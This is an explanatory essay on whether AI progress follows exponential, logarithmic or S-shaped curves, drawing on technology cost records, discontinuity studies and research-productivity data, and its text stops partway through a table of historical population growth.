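# Exponential versus logarithmic technological progress: does general-purpose AI break the pattern forecasters rely on?

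## What exponential, logarithmic and S-shaped progress mean

Forecasters usually describe a technology's progress by the shape of its curve. Exponential progress is growth by a constant percentage per year, which gives a constant doubling time. Logarithmic progress also continues, but each further step of the same size takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. People apply both labels to artificial intelligence (AI), often to the same data, and reach very different forecasts.

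The cautious forecast is based on the record of other inventions. A typical technology improves through a series of bounded advances. A new idea makes improvements possible, the gains shrink as engineers exhaust them, and further progress requires another idea. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* gives two examples from computing. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was limited by the physics of heat at the atomic scale. Metcalfe's law, under which the value of a network rises with the square of the number of users (a quadratic, though often called exponential), was limited by the number of humans.

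The other forecast rests on the fact that AI systems, unlike earlier inventions, can do some of the research that produces better AI systems. Economists use the term general-purpose technology for a technology that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. It helped people invent a great deal, but power stations could not design better power stations. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) describes a loop in which a company hands part of its coding and experiments to its current model, so the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and brings forward the one after that. The forecast depends on whether each round of help outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes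 that most people are debating whether AI has hit a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley are debating whether progress is exponential or faster still.

### Five shapes from the same start

Suppose some quantity stands at 10 in year 1 and at 20 in year 2. At least five simple rules fit those two points.

- Linear growth adds a fixed amount per year, here 10.
- Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor per year, here 2.
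- Logarithmic growth adds a fixed amount each time the year number doubles, here 10.
- Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, is fastest at half its ceiling (the inflection point), and then levels off. The ceiling here is 1,000.
- Super-exponential growth has a percentage rate that itself keeps rising, here 100% in the first year, 110% in the second, 120% in the third and so on.

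| Shape | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Logistic | 10 | 20 | 77 | 581 | 997 |
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 80 | 1,280 | 327,680 |
| Super-exponential | 10 | 20 | 92 | 3,315 | about 24 million |

Of the curves in the table, the logistic is the one that misleads forecasters. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this S-curve as exponential growth minus a term that slows it. A changes at the rate kA − kA²/K, where A is the current level, k is the growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is small, the second term is negligible and growth is almost exponential. A grows fastest at K/2 and stops growing at K, where the two terms cancel.

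In year 4 of the table, the S-curve is at 77 and the exponential is at 80. Raising the S-curve's ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 moves its value only to 79.7. So a tenfold difference in where the technology ends up changes the early data by less than 4%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives this as one reason for not fitting S-curves to its own data. The other reason is that it has seen no slowdown yet. For the same reason that early data can't reveal the height of a ceiling, a good exponential fit to that data is no evidence against one.

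Super-exponential growth is easy to confuse with singular growth, in which the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's example of super-exponential growth is a capability that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continues, the capability grows roughly as e raised to the power 0.05t², with t in months, which is very fast but still finite at every date. Singular growth requires stronger conditions on the feedback, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, because the model would stop fitting reality first.

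Progress can also speed up without changing shape. Ord points out that if AI help made every year of research worth ten, the curve would keep its shape but run ten times as fast, which could be dangerous enough. 80,000 Hours reports that the trend in test scores for models from the AI company Anthropic became about twice as steep around October 2025. A single bend like that is a change of speed, and the line would have to keep bending for the shape to change.

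### Progress over time and progress per unit of input

All the rules above describe progress over time. Many charts in AI research instead plot progress against computing power ("compute"), data or money. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up these charts with charts of progress over time, because the same technology can show steeply diminishing returns on one kind and steady progress on the other.

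The link between them takes three lines of algebra. Say capability C has logarithmic returns to an input X, so that each doubling of X adds b points:

C = a + b·log₂(X)

Say the input grows exponentially from X₀, doubling every d years:

X = X₀·2^(t/d)

The logarithm of X is then log₂(X₀) + t/d, and substituting it into the first line gives

C = [a + b·log₂(X₀)] + (b/d)·t

Everything in the square brackets is constant, so capability rises linearly over time, by b/d points per year. The logarithmic returns cancel out the exponential growth in the input.

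In an invented example of this, each doubling of compute adds 5 points. A company quadruples its compute every year for four years, and after that it can only afford to add a fixed 256 units a year.

| Year | Compute | Added that year | Capability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 120 | 10 |
| 3 | 64 | 48 | 130 | 10 |
| 4 | 256 | 192 | 140 | 10 |
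| 5 | 512 | 256 | 145 | 5 |
| 6 | 768 | 256 | 147.9 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 1,024 | 256 | 150 | 2.1 |

Over the first four years, the input needed for a 10-point gain rises from 3 units to 192. Critics are right that returns per unit of input diminish drastically, and enthusiasts are also right that progress over time does not slow.

The gains then fall sharply because the percentage growth in compute has slowed. The company is still adding more compute each year than it ever did before, and the relation between compute and capability hasn't changed. An observer who saw only the capability column might well conclude that the technology had reached its limit, when the constraint was the company's budget.

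If the company had instead kept doubling its compute every year, capability would have risen by 5 points a year. When an input grows exponentially but more slowly, capability still rises in a straight line, but less steeply. Capability stops rising only if the input stops growing or the logarithmic relation breaks down, for example because the technology nears a ceiling.

For the argument about self-improvement, the identity is more useful in reverse, working from capability back to input. With logarithmic returns, capability can accelerate over time only if the input grows faster than exponentially or if b, the yield of each doubling, rises. If b is constant, an exponential input makes capability rise only linearly, however fast the input grows. So an AI system that helps with research must keep raising the growth rate of the inputs or change the returns, because a fixed boost isn't enough.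 Better algorithms count as an input here because they substitute for extra compute. The algebra doesn't rule out such acceleration, but it also doesn't determine what b is for real systems or whether it stays constant.

### The same history on two scales

Computer chess has progressed linearly despite exponential growth in its inputs. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten noted that the ratings of chess programs had risen by about 50 points a year for decades, while computer speed and algorithms improved exponentially. He concluded that exponential inputs sometimes produce less than exponential performance.

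Some of his readers objected that the rating was hiding the exponential, and they had a point. Chess uses Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of points that A should expect to take is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. Ord explains that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. An extra 400 Elo points means ten times the strength, so Felten's 50 points a year is about 33% more strength every year, doubling roughly every 2.4 years. Over twenty years, the same game results would show up as a linear rise of 1,000 points in rating and an exponential rise in strength by a factor of about 316.

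Felten acknowledged that any straight line becomes an exponential if you exponentiate the vertical axis, and any exponential becomes a straight line if you take its logarithm. He still thought Elo was the natural choice, because chess officials adopted it and the US Chess Federation sorts human players into classes 200 Elo points wide. This seems a weak reason, because equal Elo steps can be useful for sorting people without being equally hard to achieve or equally valuable. Ord leaves open whether chess progress is best described as linear or exponential.

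Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, uses temperature to show what a scale needs to support claims about growth. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C, so we can ask whether warming is speeding up. But 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Claims about acceleration therefore need a scale with equal intervals, and claims about percentages, including every claim of exponential growth, also need a true zero. Bradley-Terry strength has both, but only for the odds of winning, and ten times the odds doesn't necessarily mean a program is ten times better at chess. Nobody has a scale for "intelligence" with either property.

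Switching between a measure and its logarithm preserves the order of the players and any ceiling. In Felten's argument for a ceiling in chess, a program that makes a wrong move 1% of the time in fifty-move games errs about once every two games, so it plays about half its games perfectly. It at least draws those games against an opponent that never errs, which earns it at least 25% of the points and puts it no more than about 200 Elo points below perfect play. Felten cited an estimate of roughly 3,600 for perfect play, with the best programs of the day at 3,400 to 3,500, and expected ratings to flatten within a few years on either scale. This fits Lewis's description of engine chess today, in which tournaments start the programs from lopsided positions because they would draw endlessly from the normal starting position.

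Other changes of scale can remove a ceiling. Ord compares reliability, the percentage of tasks a system gets right, with the average number of tasks between failures. A system fails once in 10 tasks at 90% reliability, once in 100 at 99%, and once in 1,000 at 99.9%. Plotted as reliability, this progress is an S-curve approaching its limit of 100%. Plotted as the average number of tasks between failures, it grows tenfold at each step and becomes infinite at 100% reliability, which would mean only that the system had stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

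### Two measures of AI capability

The two most common summary measures of AI progress differ in much the way that strength and Elo do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve for how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon has no maximum, although any given set of tasks eventually becomes too easy to measure further progress. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom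 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI statistically combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI fixed the index's arbitrary units by setting the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

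Epoch AI also noted that, when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that held and successive models gained a steady 10 points a year, the time horizon would double twice a year. Progress would then appear as a straight line on the index chart and as an exponential curve on the time-horizon chart. Lewis calls the two charts "essentially the same picture" with a different vertical axis.

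Counting progress in minutes or in doublings greatly changes how large a single release looks. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very noisy, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 4 minutes. The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 therefore makes up about 60% of the increase since GPT-4 when counted in minutes, but about 17% when counted in doublings. Lewis finds the first reading absurd for a minor version change, which seems right.

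Lewis suspects that the exponential trend comes from the humans. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential gains in task length. Jacob Hilton proposes a related idea in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, where the length of a task behaves like the exponential of an Elo rating. Lewis considers the objection that employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that handles tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. He thinks the link between task length and economic use is too loose for that, and regards economic indicators as the least bad summary of progress. Even these show different trends. By his account, AI companies' revenue and capital spending are growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to detect.

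## What records of past technologies show

### Why a single technology slows down

Engineers tend to make the cheapest and most obvious improvements to a technology first. The remaining ones are harder, and eventually physical limits or buyers' willingness to pay constrain further improvement, so progress usually follows an S-curve.

Some technologies have little room left to improve. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the example of coal power. A typical plant converts about one third of the coal's energy into electricity, so even raising that to two thirds would only halve the coal burned per unit of electricity. The cost of solar panels halves about every seven and a half years. Cheaper fuel is unlikely to help coal power either, because the price of coal after inflation is about what it was in 1890.

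The airspeed record took longer to flatten. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post about S-curves (sigmoids), divides the record into three or four generations of engine. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limits, then moved to a better one. Propellers, for instance, lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and jets avoided this problem. The Lockheed SR-71 set the last record, about 3,500 km/h (2,200 mph), in 1976, and Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records* still gives it as the fastest crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. Astral Codex Ten loosely calls this last generation ramjets, but the SR-71 had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed.

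Physics allowed much higher speeds than aircraft reached. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first intercontinental ballistic missiles, from 1957, travelled at around 11,000 mph. According to Astral Codex Ten, aircraft stopped getting faster partly because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. An engineer who knew only the physics would therefore have predicted a plateau at too high a speed.

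The changes of engine are also hard to see in the record itself. In *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for records that came more than ten years ahead of the previous trend. Between 1903 and 1976 it found only one, the 1956 flight of the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, at 1,132 mph (the speed is from MiGFlug's *The British Jet That Flew Faster Than the Sun*). The arrival of jets in the 1940s produced no such jump. The RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* lists the aircraft's engine as a Rolls-Royce Avon with an afterburner, which was a better jet and not a new kind of engine. AI Impacts puts average growth at 16 mph a year before that flight and 129 mph a year after it. The faster growth didn't last, since it would have taken the record past 3,700 mph by 1976.

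### How successive S-curves add up

A series of technologies can look exponential even if each generation levels off. In a hypothetical example, four generations, A to D, each follow a logistic curve. Their ceilings are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and they reach half their ceilings in years 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each initially grows by about 65% a year (k = 0.5 in the logistic formula).

| Year | A | B | C | D | Total | Growth over five years |
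|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 17 | – |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 67 | ×3.9 |
| 25 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 5.5 | 184 | ×2.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 676 | ×3.7 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 924 | 759 | 1,793 | ×2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 6,103 | ×3.4 |
| 45 | 10 | 100 | 999 | 9,241 | 10,351 | ×1.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,933 | 11,043 | ×1.1 |

Up to year 40, the total grows roughly tenfold per decade. Steady exponential growth at that rate would be 3.2-fold every five years, and the total's actual five-year growth varies around that figure. Over the whole period, the growth would look exponential, even though each component of the total is an S-curve.

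Growth then stops because there is no generation E. An observer could hardly predict this from the data in year 40. A fifth generation with a ceiling of 100,000 and a midpoint in year 50 would have raised the total in year 40 only from 6,103 to 6,773, but the total in year 50 from 11,043 to 61,043. To predict what happens next, an observer in year 40 should ask whether anyone has a working prototype of E.

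The exponential trend also depends on the S-curves' ceilings rising by a constant factor at equal intervals, as they do here. If each ceiling were higher than the last by a fixed amount, the long-run trend would be linear. If the gaps between generations shrank by a tenth each time, from 10 years to 9 to 8.1, infinitely many generations would fit into 100 years, and the trend would rise without limit as the end of that period approached.

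Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, claims that the succession accelerates. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he traced computing through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He estimated that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2001.

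Moore's law covers only the last of those methods, and progress within that method also came from a succession of techniques. For decades chipmakers mainly shrank flat transistors. When heat stopped clock speeds from rising in the mid-2000s, they put several processors on one chip, and they later redesigned the transistor as an upright fin. Such a series of improvements can last for decades. In Farmer and Lafond's 38-year record, the cost of a transistor falls by an average of 39% a year, or about 100-million-fold in total, though chipmakers needed ever more research effort to keep this up.

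Some evidence supports Kurzweil's account of the longer history. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis replied, in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), that Kurzweil was looking at the early part of a larger S-curve. A succession of methods can run out just as a single method can, as happened with nineteenth-century ships. Grace found that the size of British warships had roughly followed a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. The Great Eastern, a civilian steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, appeared about a decade before that date. It lost money for years, and no one built a larger ship for about forty years. One trend doesn't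 settle the argument about computing, but this one shows that two centuries of acceleration can end without a slowdown beforehand.

### How far past trends can be trusted

Hand-picked examples can support either side, so a better test is how well a forecaster would have done by extrapolating trends across many technologies. Farmer and Lafond gathered the cost histories of 66 technologies. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. The remaining 53 improved at very different rates. Costs fell by about 36% a year for DRAM (computer memory), 10% for solar panels and 2% for milk.

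Their model is a random walk with drift. Let y_t be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. Then

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

where μ is the average yearly change, negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model are permanent. A bad year raises the starting point for every year after it, whereas in a model with a fixed trend line costs would soon return to the line.

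To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value of y and add τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. The expected squared error is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows with the square of the horizon. With m = 5, a ten-year forecast has 10 units of squared error from future shocks and 20 from the misjudged trend. With m = 30, the second figure drops to 3.3. (If K is also an estimate, the squared error measured against that estimate is larger by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3), which matters only for short records.)

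They tested this by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted until Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years to come in clusters.

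Technologies that improved faster were less predictable, with K rising by about 0.076 for every extra 0.10 in the yearly rate of improvement. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This would be expected if some of these technologies were nearing a ceiling, but the data at those horizons are thin.

Farmer and Lafond then applied the method to solar panels. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. They forecast that the price would probably keep falling at about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Applying their formula gives a middle estimate of about 15 cents for 2030, and a range of two standard deviations either side that runs from about 2 cents to $1.18. Solar is one of the best-documented exponential trends in the sample, with 33 years of price changes, yet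 the forecast still spans a 60-fold range after 17 years. Forecasters who extend an exponential trend and quote a single number are claiming much more precision than this.

### Does progress come from time or from production?

A forecast like this assumes that costs fall over time, whatever anyone does. The main alternative is the experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. It is also called Wright's law, after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft.

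Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the two laws and four others by hindcasting on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law forecast best, and a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage per year, was a close second. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were large and erratic, a sign of overfitting. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

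Nagy and colleagues also found that information technology is unusual only in how fast it improves. Beer production and gas pipelines improve exponentially too, just more slowly. This counts against treating an exponential trend as a sign that a technology is special.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison between Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by using actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. Even so, it did only slightly better than Moore's law.

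The algebra from the previous section explains this, with cumulative production as the exponentially growing input. Under Wright's law, the logarithm of cost changes by ω for each unit increase in the logarithm of cumulative production. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r every year, the logarithm of cost changes by ωr every year, so cost falls by a constant annual percentage, as in Moore's law. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.38 and r at 0.318. Their product is −0.121, which matches the yearly trend measured directly from costs. Production of most of these technologies has grown so smoothly that it is hard to tell the two laws apart using the data.

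If factories made the same number of solar panels every year from now on, the two laws would give very different price forecasts. Under Moore's law, the price would keep falling by about 11% a year. Under Wright's law, it would still fall by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, but each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. An exponential trend may therefore result from diminishing returns on an exponentially growing input, in which case it would end when the input stopped growing.

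Lafond and colleagues add that nobody has established the direction of causation between production and costs. Production may lower costs through experience, but lower prices also raise demand and therefore production. The same uncertainty applies to any AI trend whose inputs have been growing exponentially.

### Sudden jumps

The models discussed so far treat progress as a steady trend plus noise. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, looked for cases where a technology advanced well ahead of its trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a 95-year jump.

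AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, including 39 of at least a hundred years. Many of these jumps came from trends too irregular to extrapolate confidently. After excluding those, it found ten events that clearly produced a jump of a century or more, affecting 12 of the 38 trends. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend.

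Nuclear weapons are the most famous of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from around 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and in 1945 the figure rose to about 4,500. Grace links this jump to a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material to work, and enormous spending.

Other jumps came from fairly gradual progress. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 30 mph, no faster than an ocean liner of a few years later, and it couldn't go far. Aircraft speed and range improved for the next 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, because no aircraft could cross the ocean nonstop. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. This jump would have surprised someone who followed only the transatlantic record, but it could have been anticipated from the progress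 of aircraft.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, shows how much the size of a technological jump depends on what one measures. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a short message, that was a jump equal to about 2,000 years of progress, but a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Of the 88 jumps AI Impacts counted, 73 were in 16 trends that it classed as features of products, such as the size of ships, which are desirable but far from the whole purpose of the product. Six other trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton a person could process in a day. They had two jumps, neither representing a century or more of progress. Sudden leaps seem much more common on narrow measures than in overall usefulness, although six trends is a small sample.

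The totals are also biased upwards, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about 4 of the 50 (8%) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. The survey suggests that even 8% may be too high.

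Some of the breaks produced a lasting change in the speed of progress, not just a single leap. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. After a new family of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Past technologies therefore offer precedents for trends that accelerate as well as trends that flatten.

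### Predicting the plateau too early

Solar power is the standard cautionary example for anyone who expects exponential growth to end soon. Astral Codex Ten, using a comparison by A. E. Hoekstra, describes how successive editions of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook* projected that yearly additions of solar power would level off, while the additions kept growing. Lafond and colleagues note that academic and industry forecasts also generally assumed a slowdown, because sunshine is intermittent and storing energy is hard.

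Those obstacles were real, but a forecaster can know that an obstacle exists without knowing when it will take effect. A 2014 IEA scenario with high use of renewables had solar panels supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, up from 11% in an earlier version.

Extending the growth curve also produced a poor forecast. Farmer and Lafond pointed out that if solar energy kept growing at 42.5% a year, as it had from 1983 to 2013, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They offered this as a comparison with the IEA's scenario, with the usual caveats. In 2024, solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its total energy. Percentage growth had slowed while solar was still well short of 20%, although the levelling off that the IEA kept expecting had not happened.

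Fitting an S-curve to estimate a technology's ceiling usually helps a forecaster only once growth has started to slow. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* fitted logistic curves to the number of publications on various biomedical technologies. The curves did not fit three of the technologies, apparently because these were still in their early exponential phase, when a forecaster would most like to know the ceiling.

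For trends that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In its usual mathematical form, a trend that has run for T years has a probability of s/(T + s) of ending within the next s years. A trend that has run for 30 years therefore has a 25% chance of ending within the next 10. The rule assumes we encounter the trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful, since people mostly notice trends that have already run for a long time. It is still a more sensible default than assuming the trend will end this year or never.

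All these records also favour technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which excluded any invention that failed sooner. Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies without clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost in the United States rose two- or threefold. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias in their own data, which come from published experience curves. The finding that exponential trends often last for decades therefore applies to technologies that were already doing well, and a forecaster doesn't yet know whether a young technology is one of them.

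The data are also a limited guide to AI because none of these technologies did much of its own research. Computers come closest, since engineers use them to design better chips, and their costs have fallen unusually fast for an unusually long time. But in Farmer and Lafond's sample, costs fell fastest for DNA sequencing, at about 57% a year over 13 years, even though sequencing machines are not used to design their successors.

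## What the history of economic growth and research productivity shows

### Falling research productivity

Price records leave out how much work went into each improvement. If AI systems are going to do research, the return on that work matters more than the price trend. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it by splitting growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

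They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of these workers the money could have hired, so it also includes spending on laboratories and equipment.

For the US economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital. Economists use TFP as a rough measure of technology. The number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity, or TFP growth per researcher, has fallen by a factor of 41.

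Bloom and colleagues also studied single products, because growth in the variety of products could explain this fall. If the economy keeps adding new kinds of products, the total number of researchers will rise even if each product needs no more of them than before. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. Research on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while the growth of corn yields slowed. Research on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, far more than the number of drugs approved each year. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

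| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2010s | 5.1% | 14 years |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7 years |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews this work alongside other studies and finds the same pattern across varied fields.

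Steady exponential progress has needed an exponentially growing number of researchers. To keep growing at a constant rate, the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 or 14 years. It has come close by educating more people and putting a larger share of them into research, but that share can't rise forever. AI systems might supply the extra research effort instead. On these figures, they would have to add about 5% a year to total research effort to hold growth steady, and more to speed it up.

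The yearly rates are a poor guide to how hard progress is in each field, though. The table shows research productivity falling faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but chips also improved far faster. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of chip density cut research productivity by only about 13%, whereas each doubling of the economy's TFP would cut it by about 88%. The fall per doubling is more important for self-improving AI because a faster loop reaches the harder problems sooner, and this number measures how much harder each round of improvement makes the next.

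Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find on Bloom and colleagues' measure, but questions why that measure should be the standard. The measure is based on the assumption that a fixed number of researchers should produce a fixed percentage of growth. The chip figures look very different when progress is measured by the number of transistors added each year. Chips gained roughly 3 million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher added about 165,000 times as many.

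The same problem of scale arose with chess ratings. It matters less here because the disputed forecasts are about doublings, and the number of researchers behind each doubling of chip density rose 18-fold. The criticism is more serious for the economy as a whole, where it isn't obvious that percentage growth was ever the natural pattern.

### Constant amounts or constant percentages

Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity (TFP) grows linearly. This additive rule is an alternative to the standard assumption that TFP grows exponentially.

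Suppose TFP starts at 100 and rises by 2 in the first year. After 50 years, it reaches 269 under the exponential rule and 200 under the additive rule. Under the additive rule, its growth rate also halves, from 2% to 1%, even though researchers still add 2 points each year.

In one test, Philippon fitted both rules to US data from 1947 to 1983 and compared their forecasts with actual data through 2019. The straight line stayed close, while the exponential curve rose well above it. This test somewhat favors the straight line, because the fitting period includes the unusually fast post-war growth, and almost any percentage rule fitted to a boom will overshoot. But he also used British data from 1600 to 1914 and US data from 1890, and according to NYU Stern's summary, the additive rule did better in every country with TFP data.

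In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) used a Bayesian comparison, which gives each rule an initial probability and updates it on the data. The data favoured the additive rule even when it started with a low probability. Professional forecasts of productivity also fitted the additive rule, although they show only what forecasters expect. In the abstract of a later working paper, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence for the additive rule in the United States but say only that the international data are consistent with it.

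If Philippon is right, part of the 41-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured comes from dividing a steady yearly gain by an ever larger total. Most of the fall remains, because 23 times as many researchers produce the same yearly gain. Each researcher adds about one twenty-third as much as in the 1930s.

If TFP grows additively, by a constant amount each year, incomes would still rise by a larger amount each year, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. In the standard growth model, with a third of income going to owners of capital, output per worker rises with TFP to the power 1.5. The percentage growth in incomes would still shrink over time.

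In the 2023 version of his paper, Philippon found that the straight line also steepens, with yearly increments becoming larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look exponential over a long enough period, as can a series of S-curves. The two gaps between his breaks, of 180 and 100 years, are too few to establish that breaks are coming faster. A forecaster using the additive rule would do well for decades and then be badly wrong at the next break.

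### Growth over thousands of years

Growth has sped up enormously over millennia. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains this with a feedback loop. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a larger population that produces more ideas makes everyone more productive. For most of history, people turned higher productivity into more children instead of higher incomes, so the population grew and produced still more ideas.

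In its simplest form, Kremer's model makes the growth rate of population P proportional to population itself:

growth rate of P = a·P

Each doubling of population then takes half as long as the one before, which makes this singular growth.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. The figures below, which cover the last 12,000 years, are from DeLong (1998), who used similar estimates to reconstruct world output. The growth rates are calculated from these figures.

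| Period | Population at start | Population at end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 50 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 170 million | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 265 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 425 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 720 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 1.2 billion | 0.51% |
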